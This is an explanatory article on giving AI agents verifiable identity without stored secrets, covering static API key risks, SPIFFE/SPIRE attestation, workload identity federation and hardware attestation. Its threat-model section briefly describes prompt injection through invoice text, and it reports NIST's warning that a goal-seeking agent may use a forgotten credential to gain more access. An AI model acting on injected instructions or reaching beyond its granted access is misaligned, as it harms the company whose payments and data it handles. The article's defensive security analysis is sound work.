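# Verifiable identity for AI agents without bootstrap secrets

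## Why is a stored secret a poor way to identify an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and uses tools until a task ends. The model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, the harness, builds the model's input and carries out the tool calls in its output by sending requests to databases, payment systems, cloud storage and other services. Each service has to check whether a request really comes from the agent it appears to come from, and whether that agent is allowed to make it. The quick way to do both is with a stored secret. Somebody generates an API key, a long random string that the service accepts in place of a login, and puts it where the agent can read it and send it with every request.

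Engineers who run large fleets of software can identify a workload without placing a secret in it beforehand. A workload is a running process, container or virtual machine that counts as one party for security purposes, and an agent is a workload with a language model in the loop. The platform that starts a workload observes which software it is and vouches for it, and an issuing authority then gives the workload a credential that soon expires.

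A company that pays a few hundred suppliers might use an AI agent to process their invoices. The agent runs in a container, an isolated package of a program and its files, on a machine the company rents from a cloud provider. It reads each PDF invoice, looks up the supplier and the order in an accounting database, and prepares a payment that a member of the finance staff releases. With stored secrets, the agent needs four keys, one each for reading the document store, querying the database, calling a hosted language model and creating draft payments.

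### Names, proofs and permissions

Identification gives a workload a name, such as "invoice-agent". This name is an identifier, and it proves nothing because any program can send it. Authentication checks that the sender is entitled to the name, and the data a workload uses to pass that check are its credential. Authorisation determines whether the holder of the name may do a particular thing, such as draft a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, treats authorisation as the central question for any service and authentication as the source of the verifiable identity needed to answer it. When an agent works on a person's behalf, there are two parties to authenticate, the agent's software and the person who delegated the job.

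Possession of an API key serves as name, proof and permission at once. The payment service looks the key up in a table to find an account and its permissions. If a reporting script uses the same key as the invoice agent, the payment service cannot tell the two apart, and neither can an auditor who later reads its logs.

The name could also refer to several different things. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running workload, and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. One agent configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once. A workload credential identifies which execution is making the request but doesn't guarantee what that execution will do next.

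### Signatures, certificates and tokens

A workload can prove its identity without sending its secret. It generates two linked numbers, a private key *sk* that it keeps and a public key *pk* that it can share with anyone. To sign a message *m*, it computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone who has *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if the matching private key signed exactly that message. Nobody knows a practical way to produce a valid *s* without *sk*. To authenticate the workload, a service sends it a fresh random number, the workload signs the number, and the service verifies the signature. Someone who records this exchange can't reuse the signature, because the service will send a different number next time, whereas someone who records a request containing an API key can reuse the key.

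The check shows that the other side holds the private key that matches *pk*, but not that *pk* belongs to the invoice agent. To establish that, an authority signs a certificate, a short document that ties *pk* to the name "invoice-agent" until a stated time. A service that knows the authority's public key can then verify certificates for workloads it has never interacted with. The certificate need not be secret, because it is useless without the private key.

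The authority can also sign a set of statements, called claims, and give the result to the workload to present to a service. The usual format is the JSON Web Token, which *JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) defines as a set of claims that can be signed, encrypted or both. The claims typically state who issued the token, whom it concerns, which service should accept it and when it expires. A valid signature shows that the authority wrote the claims and that nobody has altered them since, but it does not show who is presenting them.

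A plain token of this kind is a bearer token, so it works for whoever presents it, as an API key does. But it is much less useful to a thief if it opens only one service for ten minutes. Sender-constrained tokens are even harder to misuse if stolen, because a service accepts them only from a party that also proves it holds a particular private key.

### The regress

Suppose the company moves the payment key from the agent's configuration file into a vault, a server that keeps secrets encrypted and releases them to authorised callers. This is an improvement, because the company can now replace the key in one place and see who fetched it. But the vault has to authenticate the invoice agent before it releases anything, and if it uses a password, that password has to be in the container when the container starts. A second vault could hold the password, but the agent would then need another password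 to access the second vault.

One credential unlocks the payment key, another unlocks that credential, and so on. However long the chain is, it ends in a credential that a person or a deployment script placed in the workload in advance. This is the bootstrap secret, or "secret zero", and anyone who copies it can fetch everything else in the chain.

Moving a key from a configuration file to a vault solves only part of the problem. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) presents an open-source wrapper from the security company Astrix that fetches a tool server's key from a cloud vault at start-up and puts it into the server's environment variables, which are named values that a process receives when it starts. The configuration file no longer contains the key, but the wrapper still needs some way to authenticate to the vault, and the key still ends up in the running process. Skverer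 concedes that the tool alone does not address keys that grant too much access or last too long.

Public-key cryptography alone does not solve this problem either. A workload can generate its own key pair when it starts, so nobody has to install a private key in advance. But before the authority signs a certificate for the public key, it still needs a way to tell whose key it is, because any program on the network could send it a public key with the name "invoice-agent" attached.

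A verifier can instead identify a workload by what its platform observes, rather than by a secret the workload holds. The cloud provider knows which virtual machine it started and for which customer. The operating system on that machine can identify which process opened a connection, under which user account and in which container. These facts aren't secret, but an attacker gains nothing by knowing them, because the verifier gets them from the platform and ignores what the workload claims about itself. This kind of evidence is called attestation, and it is the basis of SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, and its implementation, SPIRE. Otsuka and colleagues describe the issuer as verifying properties of the requesting process before giving it a credential.

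When the platform identifies an agent, the company still depends on the platform's own keys, but it already trusted the platform. Whoever runs an ordinary cloud machine can read the invoice agent's memory and replace its program, so a company that doesn't trust the platform to identify its workloads has little reason to trust it to run them. With a stored secret, the company still has to trust the platform, and it also depends on the security of every file, log and laptop the secret has spread to.

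### What is wrong with static keys for agents

The problems with long-lived keys are decades old. In *Back to the Future*, a post published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo argue that hurried agent projects are bringing those problems back. They drew their topics partly from public comments on NIST's February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

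They first object that a static key does not prove identity, since any person or program that has the key can call the service. People make this worse when they lend agents their own logins, which NIST describes as a common pattern. If a finance clerk gives the invoice agent her password, the bank's records will show that she drafted every payment. Financial transactions often require that nobody can plausibly deny having done what the records show. The post proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding it to the user or system that operates it.

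The second complaint about stored secrets is that they grant too much access. The post says that API keys open a service without finer limits. This isn't true of every service, since some let customers restrict a key to certain operations, but an unrestricted key is easier to create. The invoice agent only needs to draft payments, but a key for the whole payment account would also let it release them. NIST adds that, unlike ordinary software, an agent pursuing a goal may try unexpected tools, or come across a forgotten credential and use it to gain more access. The post warns of this risk but gives no example of it happening. It also says that moving to a modern authorisation system does not automatically narrow permissions.

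Many agents exist only for the length of one task, but their keys keep working afterward. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret detection, has retested the same set of leaked credentials for several years. It reports in *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that more than 64% of the credentials that worked in 2022 still worked in January 2026, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. For the most part, their owners had never revoked them.

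The last complaint is that stored secrets get copied. NIST finds plaintext keys in configuration files, markdown files and logs. An agent adds more copies, because whatever enters the model's input tends to be saved somewhere. In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) trace how a key that a user pastes into a prompt can reach the conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages. They work at a company that sells a credential vault, and they analyze where copies can arise but don't count them.

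*How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) measured credential leaks in skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. The study took a random sample of 17,022 skills from a marketplace of about 170,000, searched their text and code for credential handling, and ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials. It found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. Debugging statements that printed a credential made up 73.5% of the flaws caused by carelessness. These statements are more serious here than in most software because agent frameworks feed a script's printed output back into the model's input, so the credential becomes part of the conversation and somebody can retrieve it by asking. Secrets that developers had removed from 107 original repositories also remained in more than 50 independent copies of those projects.

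Developers who use static keys have some justification. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) points out that many services offer no better method, so a developer who wants to connect one has to ask the user for a key. The better method it refers to is OAuth, a framework in which a service issues a limited, usually short-lived token after the user consents. NIST argues that narrowly scoped tokens for a single service are already possible where OAuth or an equivalent is available. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse, which were still a draft when the Trail of Bits post appeared.

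### How common static keys are

The most quoted figures are about the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic released in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools. MCP servers, the programs that offer these tools, often need a credential for the service behind them. For the Astrix survey of October 2025, Skverer collected 5,205 code repositories and used a language model to classify their README files. About 53% of servers relied on static API keys or access tokens, and about 8.5% relied on OAuth. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

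About 30% of the repositories did not contain a real server, so the percentages appear to be based on some 3,700 servers rather than 5,200. In another 26.4% of cases, the README mentioned credentials but the model could not determine which kind. Static secrets make up about 86% of what remains after excluding those cases and the roughly 12% that needed no credential. A README also describes what a developer expected users to do, which may differ from what a careful company does in production, and Astrix sells a product for this problem. These limitations make the exact ratio uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for how heavily static keys outnumber OAuth in this sample.

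Newer figures exist, but they measure something else. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, probed 7,973 live servers on the internet and recorded what a caller has to present to get in:

| What the server demands | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

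The 8.5% and 30% figures measure different things, so they don't show that OAuth use rose over those seven months. Skverer looked at the credentials that servers use to access the services behind them, while Zhou and colleagues looked at the credentials that servers require from their callers. A server can require OAuth from its callers and still use a static key for its database. Many of the open servers were also tests or demonstrations, although one exposed more than 5,000 customer records. Using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a server is secure, either. Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they could fully test.

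Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reported a worse result from a smaller scan. Of 414 internet-facing servers audited in July 2026, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a figure that includes both servers with a static key and servers with no protection at all. The two results probably differ more because of how each scan found its servers than because of any change between spring and summer.

GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP-related configuration files on public GitHub pages and confirmed that 2,117 of them were valid. It is harder to count how many leaked keys have been used.

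Surveys of organisations also show agents using shared credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite one in which 45.6% ran agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. In a Postman survey of nearly 9,000 people, reported second-hand in Control Institute's *AI Agent Identity vs. Shared API Keys* (November 2026), about three in ten let agents use the same credentials as other programs. The survey questions differ too much for the results to be averaged. Shared and static credentials are clearly still ordinary practice for agents, but no available figure gives their share across all deployments.

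### Five adversaries

How much a company gains by giving up stored secrets depends on who is attacking it. The change hinders an attacker who collects leaked keys far more than one who can persuade the agent to misuse its own authority. For the invoice agent, five adversaries are worth distinguishing.

1. A remote credential thief never touches the company's machine. The thief finds the payment key in a public repository, a log or a chat transcript and uses it from elsewhere. Against a static key, that is the whole attack.

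2. Another workload on the same machine may be able to read the invoice agent's files or environment variables, and it can often reach the same local network addresses. GitGuardian studied data from 6,943 machines that the Shai-Hulud 2 attack had compromised through tampered software packages, and found 33,185 distinct secrets on them. Some 59% of the machines were automated build servers, the rest mostly people's own computers.

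3. Someone who manipulates the agent through its input needs no access to the machine and never sees a credential. A supplier, or a person posing as one, writes text into an invoice that the model treats as an instruction, which is known as prompt injection. The agent then uses its own valid credential on the attacker's behalf.

4. A workload can be hostile from the start. The company installs an invoice agent, or a component of one, that somebody built to steal. Of the skills that Chen and colleagues sampled, 83 were malicious by design; the marketplace has since removed them. A platform that vouches for such a workload is vouching truthfully, since this is indeed the program that the company chose to run.

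5. The operator of the machine is the cloud provider, or anyone with full administrative control over the host. The operator can read the agent's memory and change its software. Where identity rests on the platform's word, a dishonest operator can also vouch for a program that is not the invoice agent at all.

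## How can a workload get its first credential without being given a secret?

The invoice agent can start without a password because the platform it runs on can identify it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework For Everyone, is a standard for turning what the platform observes into credentials. It specifies the formats of a workload's name and of the credential that contains it, and how the workload requests that credential. SPIRE, the SPIFFE Runtime Environment, is open-source software that implements the standard. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) traces the design to systems that Google, Facebook and Netflix built for their own use.

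SPIRE has a central server, which holds the signing keys, and a SPIRE agent on every machine that hosts workloads. The SPIRE agent is ordinary software with no language model. The server cannot inspect the invoice agent's process over the network. The SPIRE agent can, but it runs on a machine the server has not yet verified. SPIRE therefore checks the machine first, then the process.

### Registering the invoice agent

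An administrator first tells the server which workload to expect and what to call it. The name, or SPIFFE ID, looks like a web address, such as `spiffe://example.org/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent`. Here `example.org` is the trust domain, the set of workloads whose identities come from one authority, and the rest is a path that identifies the workload. The SPIFFE identity specification gives each trust domain its own root keys, so a credential from one domain fails validation in another unless the two domains agree to recognise each other's keys.

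Suppose the company runs its containers with Kubernetes, a system that starts and restarts containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Kubernetes runs them in pods, each made up of one or more containers on the same machine. Every pod belongs to a namespace, a named division of the cluster, and runs under a service account, an account meant for software. The company needs two registration entries, one for its machines and one for the invoice agent. The entries below come from SPIFFE's *Quickstart for Kubernetes*, except for the invoice agent's name, namespace and account.

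| | Machine entry | Invoice agent's entry |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE ID | `spiffe://example.org/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent` | `spiffe://example.org/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent` |
| Parent | `spiffe://example.org/spire/server` | `spiffe://example.org/ns/spire/sa/spire-agent` |
| Selectors | `k8s_psat:cluster:demo-cluster`, `k8s_psat:agent_ns:spire`, `k8s_psat:agent_sa:spire-agent` | `k8s:ns:finance`, `k8s:sa:invoice-agent` |

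A selector is a property that SPIRE can verify before it issues an identity. The machine entry covers every SPIRE agent in `demo-cluster` that runs in the `spire` namespace under the `spire-agent` account. The invoice agent's entry covers any workload in the `finance` namespace under the `invoice-agent` account, as long as the request comes through one of those SPIRE agents. SPIFFE's *Registering workloads* calls this shared machine identity a node alias. With a node alias, the administrator doesn't have to register the invoice agent separately for each machine on which Kubernetes might start it.

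Neither entry contains a secret, so an attacker gains nothing by reading them, but anyone who can write them can give the invoice agent's name to any program in the cluster.

### Checking the machine

The server generates its own signing key when it starts. By default it also signs its own certificate, although a company can connect it to an existing certificate authority. When a SPIRE agent starts on a machine, it generates its own key pair and connects to the server. The agent and server each have to establish who the other is.

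The SPIRE agent checks the server against a trust bundle, a collection of the public keys that count as authoritative for the trust domain. It needs a first copy of this bundle before it connects. In the Kubernetes quickstart, the server publishes the bundle inside the cluster, where the SPIRE agents can read it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists other options, such as a file that an administrator copies to the machine or a download from an HTTPS address. SPIRE thus removes the need to deliver a secret to each machine, but the bundle, which can be public, must still arrive unaltered. A SPIRE agent that skips the check on the server, which the reference allows for testing, could end up following instructions from an impostor.

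The server checks the SPIRE agent by node attestation, in which the agent presents evidence about its machine that a third party has produced. In this cluster the evidence is a projected service-account token, a JSON Web Token that Kubernetes signs and places in the SPIRE agent's pod. Kubernetes can validate these tokens through its Token Review API, according to SPIFFE's *Configuring SPIRE*. The server also checks the token's audience, the recipient for which Kubernetes made it, and compares the token's service account with a list of permitted accounts. It denies attestation to any account not on the list, according to the code's documentation on pkg.go.dev. The invoice agent's pod may also have a genuine token, but that token names the wrong account.

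If the server verifies the evidence, it signs a certificate for the SPIRE agent's public key. From then on, the SPIRE agent uses the certificate to open mutual TLS connections, which are encrypted and require both sides to present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key. Over such a connection, the server sends only the registration entries that apply to the SPIRE agent's machine.

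### Identifying the process

The SPIRE agent does much of its work before the invoice agent asks for anything. As SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes, it requests credentials for all the workloads its machine may host and keeps them ready. For the invoice agent, it generates a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*, and sends the server a signing request that contains *pk*. The server checks that this SPIRE agent may ask for the invoice agent's identity. It then uses its own key, *sk*ₛ, to compute

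*s* = Sign(*sk*ₛ, (SPIFFE ID, *pk*, expiry time))

and returns a certificate made up of the signed fields and *s*. This is an X.509-SVID, where SVID stands for SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document and X.509 is the usual certificate format on the internet. The private key never crosses the network.

When the invoice agent's container starts, its harness connects to the Workload API and requests its identity without giving a name or password. The connection usually goes through a Unix domain socket, a kind of file that processes on the same machine use to exchange data. SPIFFE's Workload Endpoint specification forbids the API from requiring direct authentication, because a newly started workload is not expected to have a secret. The specification also requires the API to identify the caller without relying on the caller's active participation.

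The SPIRE agent instead queries the operating system's kernel for the ID of the process at the other end of the socket. It passes the ID to plug-ins that look up more about the process. A Unix plug-in finds the user and group the process runs under. A Kubernetes plug-in identifies the process's pod and requests a description of it from the kubelet, the Kubernetes program on that machine. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the result for one container in a test cluster. The Kubernetes plug-in alone returned 16 selectors, including the pod's namespace, service account, name and labels, and a cryptographic fingerprint of the container's image, the package of files it started from.

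The SPIRE agent gives a workload the credential for a registration entry only if the plug-ins observe every selector listed in that entry. Any other selectors they observe don't affect the match. The invoice agent's entry lists only the `finance` namespace and the `invoice-agent` account, so the pod's name and image can change and it will still match. Adding a selector to an entry can reduce the number of workloads that qualify but never increase it. If a process matches several entries, it receives several identities, and if it matches none, the agent refuses the request.

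Once the harness receives the SVID, its private key and the trust bundle, it can open a mutual TLS connection to the accounting database. The database checks that the certificate's signature leads back to a key in its own copy of the trust bundle, that the certificate has not expired, and that the SPIFFE ID is one it expects. The harness does the same with the database's certificate. Neither has to contact the SPIRE server during the exchange.

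Vega lists access rights among SPIFFE's explicit non-goals, so the database or a separate policy engine must determine whether `invoice-agent` may read the supplier table.

### Lifetimes and renewal

SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives these default lifetimes:

| Credential | Default lifetime |
|---|---|
| Server's signing key | 24 hours |
| X.509-SVID | 1 hour |
| Join token, a one-time password for a new machine | 10 minutes |
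| JWT-SVID, an identity in token form | 5 minutes |

The SPIRE agent replaces an X.509-SVID when half its lifetime has passed. If the invoice agent's certificate is valid from 09:00 to 10:00, the SPIRE agent obtains a new key and certificate at about 09:30. The harness should keep its connection to the Workload API open, because the replacement arrives over that connection without a further request. Someone who copies the private key at 09:10 can impersonate the invoice agent until 10:00, even after losing access to the machine.

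Early renewal also protects against outages. A certificate with lifetime *L* normally has at least *L*/2 left when the server fails, or 30 minutes by default. Once it expires, workloads can no longer prove who they are, and services that follow SPIFFE's model refuse them. Cappos, Gilman and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scrutinizing SPIRE to Sensibly Strengthen SPIFFE Security (Part One)* that an attack on the identity system's availability can therefore spread to everything that relies on it. A company can configure its SPIRE agents to renew certificates early enough to cover a longer outage, but the smallest setting is 24 hours, and SPIRE requires at least 12 more hours before renewal begins. The certificates must then last at least 36 hours, and a stolen key may remain usable for just as long.

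An administrator can stop further renewals by deleting the invoice agent's registration entry. The SPIRE agent also withdraws the SVID over the open connection, and under SPIFFE's Workload API specification, the workload should then stop using it. A hostile workload could keep using the certificate until it expires, unless the services it contacts check a list of revoked certificates.

The JWT-SVID is for connections where a certificate doesn't work. For example, a load balancer may end the encrypted connection and open a new one to the service behind it. The service then never sees the caller's certificate, but it can receive a token sent inside the request. The SPIRE server signs the token, and the workload has to name an audience when requesting it. Because a JWT-SVID is a bearer token, anyone who intercepts it can present it to that audience until it expires. For this reason, Vega advises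 using X.509-SVIDs wherever possible.

### What can vouch for a machine

The Kubernetes token is one of several kinds of evidence that a SPIRE server accepts for a machine.

| Evidence | Who vouches for the machine | What has to be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud-signed instance document | The cloud provider | Nothing secret |
| Kubernetes projected token | The cluster | Nothing secret; the cluster creates the token when the pod starts |
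| TPM key | A security chip and whoever certified its key | A certified private key inside the chip |
| Join token | The administrator who delivers it | A secret |

Amazon's cloud, AWS, gives each virtual machine an instance identity document that identifies the machine and the account that owns it. The SPIRE agent reads this document from the metadata service, a local address that provides information about the machine, and forwards it to the SPIRE server. AWS's *Verify the instance identity document for an Amazon EC2 instance* describes how any recipient can check Amazon's signature on the document. The SPIRE server can also query AWS for other properties, such as the machine's tags, and turn them into selectors. A company could then register the invoice agent only for machines with a `finance` tag.

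The signature proves that Amazon issued the document, but not that the sender is the machine it describes. *AWS Identity Document*, Defakto's documentation for a commercial identity product that uses the same evidence, warns that any application on the machine can obtain the signed document, and that a thief can replay it from anywhere for as long as the machine runs. Vega notes that some kinds of evidence are safe to use only once. For these, the server can accept a machine's evidence the first time and refuse it later, while the SPIRE agent renews the certificate it already has. An attacker who used the evidence before the real SPIRE agent did would still succeed, but the real agent would then fail to attest, which would reveal the theft.

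A projected token is also a bearer token, but it expires and can name a particular audience. Vega calls it more tightly scoped, and so more secure, than an ordinary service-account token. Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* proposed that the signed token name the machine on which the pod runs, as well as the pod itself. A verifier could then compare that machine with the one the caller comes from, without having to look up the pod, and reject a token that had been moved to another machine.

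A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds a private key in a separate chip, which makes the evidence much harder to copy than a document or token.

A company's own server room may have no platform that can identify a machine. In that case, an administrator can create a join token on the SPIRE server and give it to the new machine's SPIRE agent. The server accepts the token because it created it, so whoever presents it first receives the machine's identity. A join token is a bootstrap secret, and SPIFFE's documentation calls it a pre-shared key. The company therefore still has a secret zero, but a much less dangerous one. The token works once, expires after ten minutes by default, and goes to a SPIRE agent rather than to the invoice agent. The company needs one for each new machine instead of one for each workload. SPIRE also accepts a certificate that the machine already has, but somebody must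 have put that certificate and its private key there earlier.

### Exchanging the identity for a cloud's credential

The company's own database can check an SVID against the trust bundle, but the cloud provider's document store accepts only credentials that the provider has issued. With workload identity federation, the workload can instead present a signed token from an issuer that the customer has registered, and the provider returns a temporary credential of its own. Segat (2026), in *Federating Trust Perimeters*, traces the term to Google Cloud in 2021 and describes federation as a practice that other providers then adopted, rather than a single standard.

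The administrator registers the company's SPIRE server with the cloud as an issuer and writes a rule that links the invoice agent's identity to a role allowed to read invoices. From then on, the exchange runs without an administrator:

1. The harness asks the Workload API for a JWT-SVID whose audience is the cloud's token service.
2. It sends the JWT-SVID to that service.
3. The token service obtains the issuer's public keys, verifies the signature and compares the claims with the rule.
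4. It returns a temporary credential for the role, which the harness uses to open the document store.

The same method can replace the key the invoice agent uses to access its language model. According to Anthropic's *Use WIF with SPIFFE*, the Claude API accepts JWT-SVIDs from any SPIFFE implementation whose tokens are compatible with OpenID Connect, a widely used identity standard. Anthropic can find the issuer's public keys through a document at a public HTTPS address, or the company can register the keys directly. With direct registration, the company doesn't have to publish anything, but SPIRE's signing keys last only 24 hours by default, so it would have to automate updates to the registered keys or extend the signing keys' lifetime.

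The exchange is only as strict as the rule. Besides verifying the signature and the expiry time, the token service has to compare three claims with values that the customer has set:

- *Issuer* (`iss`) is the authority that signed the token. The service must verify the signature with keys it has associated with that issuer in advance, because an attacker can always create an issuer and sign a token that names the invoice agent.

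- *Subject* (`sub`) is the workload, here `spiffe://example.org/ns/finance/sa/invoice-agent`. If the rule checks only the issuer, every workload in the company's trust domain can obtain the invoice agent's role. A rule that accepts any subject beginning with `spiffe://example.org/ns/finance/` is narrower, but still admits everything in the finance namespace.

- *Audience* (`aud`) is the intended recipient. The invoice agent might send a JWT-SVID to a reporting service, which could forward it to the cloud's token service. If nobody checks the audience, the reporting service obtains the agent's cloud role. The token's five-minute lifetime is little protection, because the credential that comes back has a lifetime of its own.

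A missing subject check does the most damage when many organisations share one issuer. A hosted build service, for example, may sign tokens for all its customers' jobs under a single issuer name. If a company trusts that issuer and sets no condition on the subject, any other customer of the build service can run a job, obtain a valid token and exchange it for the company's cloud role, without stealing a key or forging a signature.

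SPIFFE applies a similar rule when two trust domains recognise each other. A verifier must check a JWT-SVID with the keys of the trust domain named in its subject. Otherwise, if the company trusts a supplier's keys in order to verify the supplier's own workloads, the supplier could use those keys to sign a token in the name of the company's invoice agent.

Segat criticises the need to register each issuer by hand. Manual registration is manageable for a company with one cloud and one model provider, but it works much less well for agents that encounter unfamiliar services from other organisations. For those agents, Segat proposes a shared ledger of trusted authorities.

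The invoice agent began with four stored keys. Federation can replace the keys for the document store and the language model. The database can accept the X.509-SVID directly, as Vega describes for MySQL. The payment service may accept only an API key, which would then stay in a vault. The agent can open the vault with its SVID instead of a password, so it still relies on one long-lived key but no longer needs a bootstrap secret to get it. Otsuka and colleagues report that HashiCorp's Vault added built-in SPIFFE authentication in version 1.21.

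### What the scheme takes on trust

Any process that can reach the Workload API can ask it for an identity, because the API can't reject a caller before inspecting it. This is safe only if the SPIRE agent can reliably identify the caller. SPIFFE therefore recommends a local socket and advises against serving several machines from one endpoint. Requests must also carry a fixed header, which isn't secret but blocks many attacks in which an outsider tricks a program on the machine into sending a request for them. A neighbouring container that opens the socket should receive only its own identity, or none. In Unit 42's test cluster, for example, a process outside a registered pod asked for an identity and was refused.

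Workloads with the same selectors get the same identity. The Kubernetes quickstart registers its sample workload with the selectors `k8s:ns:default` and `k8s:sa:default`. Unit 42 points out that this entry covers any pod in the default namespace that uses the default service account. Kubernetes assigns both values to a pod when nobody chooses others, so a company that copied the quickstart into production would give one identity to every pod left on those defaults.

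The invoice agent's entry has a milder version of this weakness. It specifies where the software runs and under which account, but not which program it is. Anyone allowed to start pods in the `finance` namespace under the `invoice-agent` account can start a different program and obtain the invoice agent's SVID. A script that the harness runs inside the agent's container can also obtain it, because both processes have the same Kubernetes attributes. An administrator can exclude other programs by adding the image's fingerprint to the entry. Vega's example of a payments service does this by combining a machine's security group, a namespace, a service account and an image ID. Somebody then has to update the entry with every release, and the image still doesn't distinguish the harness from a script that it runs.

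The scheme fails on a machine that an attacker controls. Unit 42 showed that someone with root access (full administrative control) can make the SPIRE agent identify the attacker's process as another workload on the same machine and issue it a genuine SVID. Unit 42 has not seen the technique used in a real attack. It recommends restricting root access, forbidding containers with special privileges over the host, and relying less on selectors that are easy to fake. None of these measures helps once the attacker has root, and Unit 42 advises companies to treat a compromised machine as the loss of every identity within its reach.

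The number of identities an attacker can obtain from a compromised machine depends on how the administrator wrote the entries. In the example, all SPIRE agents in the cluster share one parent identity, so the server authorises each of them to obtain the invoice agent's SVID, even on machines where the invoice agent has never run. An attacker who took over the least protected machine in the cluster could therefore reach the payment process. The company can limit this risk by registering finance workloads under a smaller group of machines and making Kubernetes run them only there. It should also limit its use of a SPIRE feature that lets a chosen program collect SVIDs for other workloads because, according to SPIFFE's documentation, such a program can impersonate all of them.

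Vega lists public talks by engineers whose companies use SPIRE, including Square, which secures communication across hybrid infrastructure with it, Uber, which connected it to its workload schedulers, and Bloomberg, which identifies machines by their TPMs. The SPIRE server is the most valuable target, because its keys can sign a credential for any name in the trust domain. Large deployments, which Vega says can include hundreds of thousands of machines, run several servers over one database to handle the load. An attacker who can write to that database doesn't have to steal a signing key. They can register their own program under the invoice agent's name, or add their own public key to the trust bundle, after which every workload that receives the bundle will accept certificates they have signed. If the servers get their authority from an existing certificate authority, a compromise of that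 authority is equally serious. Vega recommends dividing a company into several smaller trust domains with separate authorities, so that one break-in doesn't expose them all.

SPIFFE's own threat analysis leaves out the first check, node attestation, which verifies the machine, because it varies so much between platforms. The analysis assumes instead that an administrator has given each SPIRE agent its identity by hand. Cappos and colleagues published it on the project's blog. It covers an early version of SPIRE, 0.6.1, and groups attacks by the component the attacker starts from and the component they target.

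## What does hardware attestation add to that proof?

SPIRE can't reliably identify the invoice agent on a machine where an attacker has root access, because the SPIRE agent depends on the operating system. Hardware attestation uses a chip outside the administrator's control, which records the software that the machine started and signs the record with a key meant never to leave the chip. A service can then check which program is running, as well as its name, before giving it anything of value.

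*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a common vocabulary for such checks. It comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardises internet protocols. The document describes a range of protection for the component that does the observing. Ordinary process isolation with restricted root access, which is roughly what a SPIRE agent has, is at the low end. A protected processor mode is stronger, and specialised hardware that resists physical attacks on the chip is stronger still.

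### One exchange, step by step

The evidence consists mostly of measurements. A measurement is usually a cryptographic hash, a short number H(*x*) computed from a file *x*. Changing the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. RFC 9334 defines seven roles for producing and checking this evidence. Two belong to the people who set the policies, the verifier owner and the relying party owner. The other five are:

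| Role | Task | In the invoice agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about itself | The virtual machine that runs the agent |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with a policy and issues a result | An attestation service that the company runs |
| Relying party | Uses the result to decide what to allow | The vault that holds the payment key |
| Endorser | Vouches that the hardware produces reliable evidence | The chip's manufacturer |
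| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements of approved software | The company's build system |

The manufacturer has certified the public half of the chip's attestation key, and the chip holds the private half, *ak*. When the invoice agent starts, the exchange could run as follows:

1. The verifier sends a nonce *n*, a random number that it has never used before.
2. The harness generates a key pair, *sk* and *pk*, and passes *n* and H(*pk*) to the chip.
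3. The chip adds *M*, its measurement of the software that started, and computes *s* = Sign(*ak*, (*M*, *n*, H(*pk*))).
4. The virtual machine sends the verifier the signed fields, *s*, *pk* and the manufacturer's certificate.
5. The verifier checks the certificate and the signature. It also checks that *n* is the number it sent, that *pk* has the hash in the evidence, and that *M* is on the list of approved measurements.
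6. The verifier signs a result that names *pk*. The harness presents this to the vault and proves that it holds *sk*.

Without the nonce, an attacker could record valid evidence, replace the program, and send the recording later. Without H(*pk*), an attacker could intercept fresh evidence from the real invoice agent and present it with a different public key. The binding works only while *sk* stays inside the software that the chip measured.

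The nonce shows that the chip signed the evidence after the verifier asked for it. But the chip may have taken the measurement when the machine started, perhaps weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues also note that the machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. A verifier can reduce the time between the evidence and the present by asking more often, but can't eliminate it.

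In the exchange above, the attester carries the result to the relying party. RFC 9334 calls this the passport model. An SVID works in much the same way, with the SPIRE server as verifier. In the background-check model, the vault instead receives the raw evidence and forwards it to the verifier. The vault then gets a current answer each time, but it can't work without the verifier.

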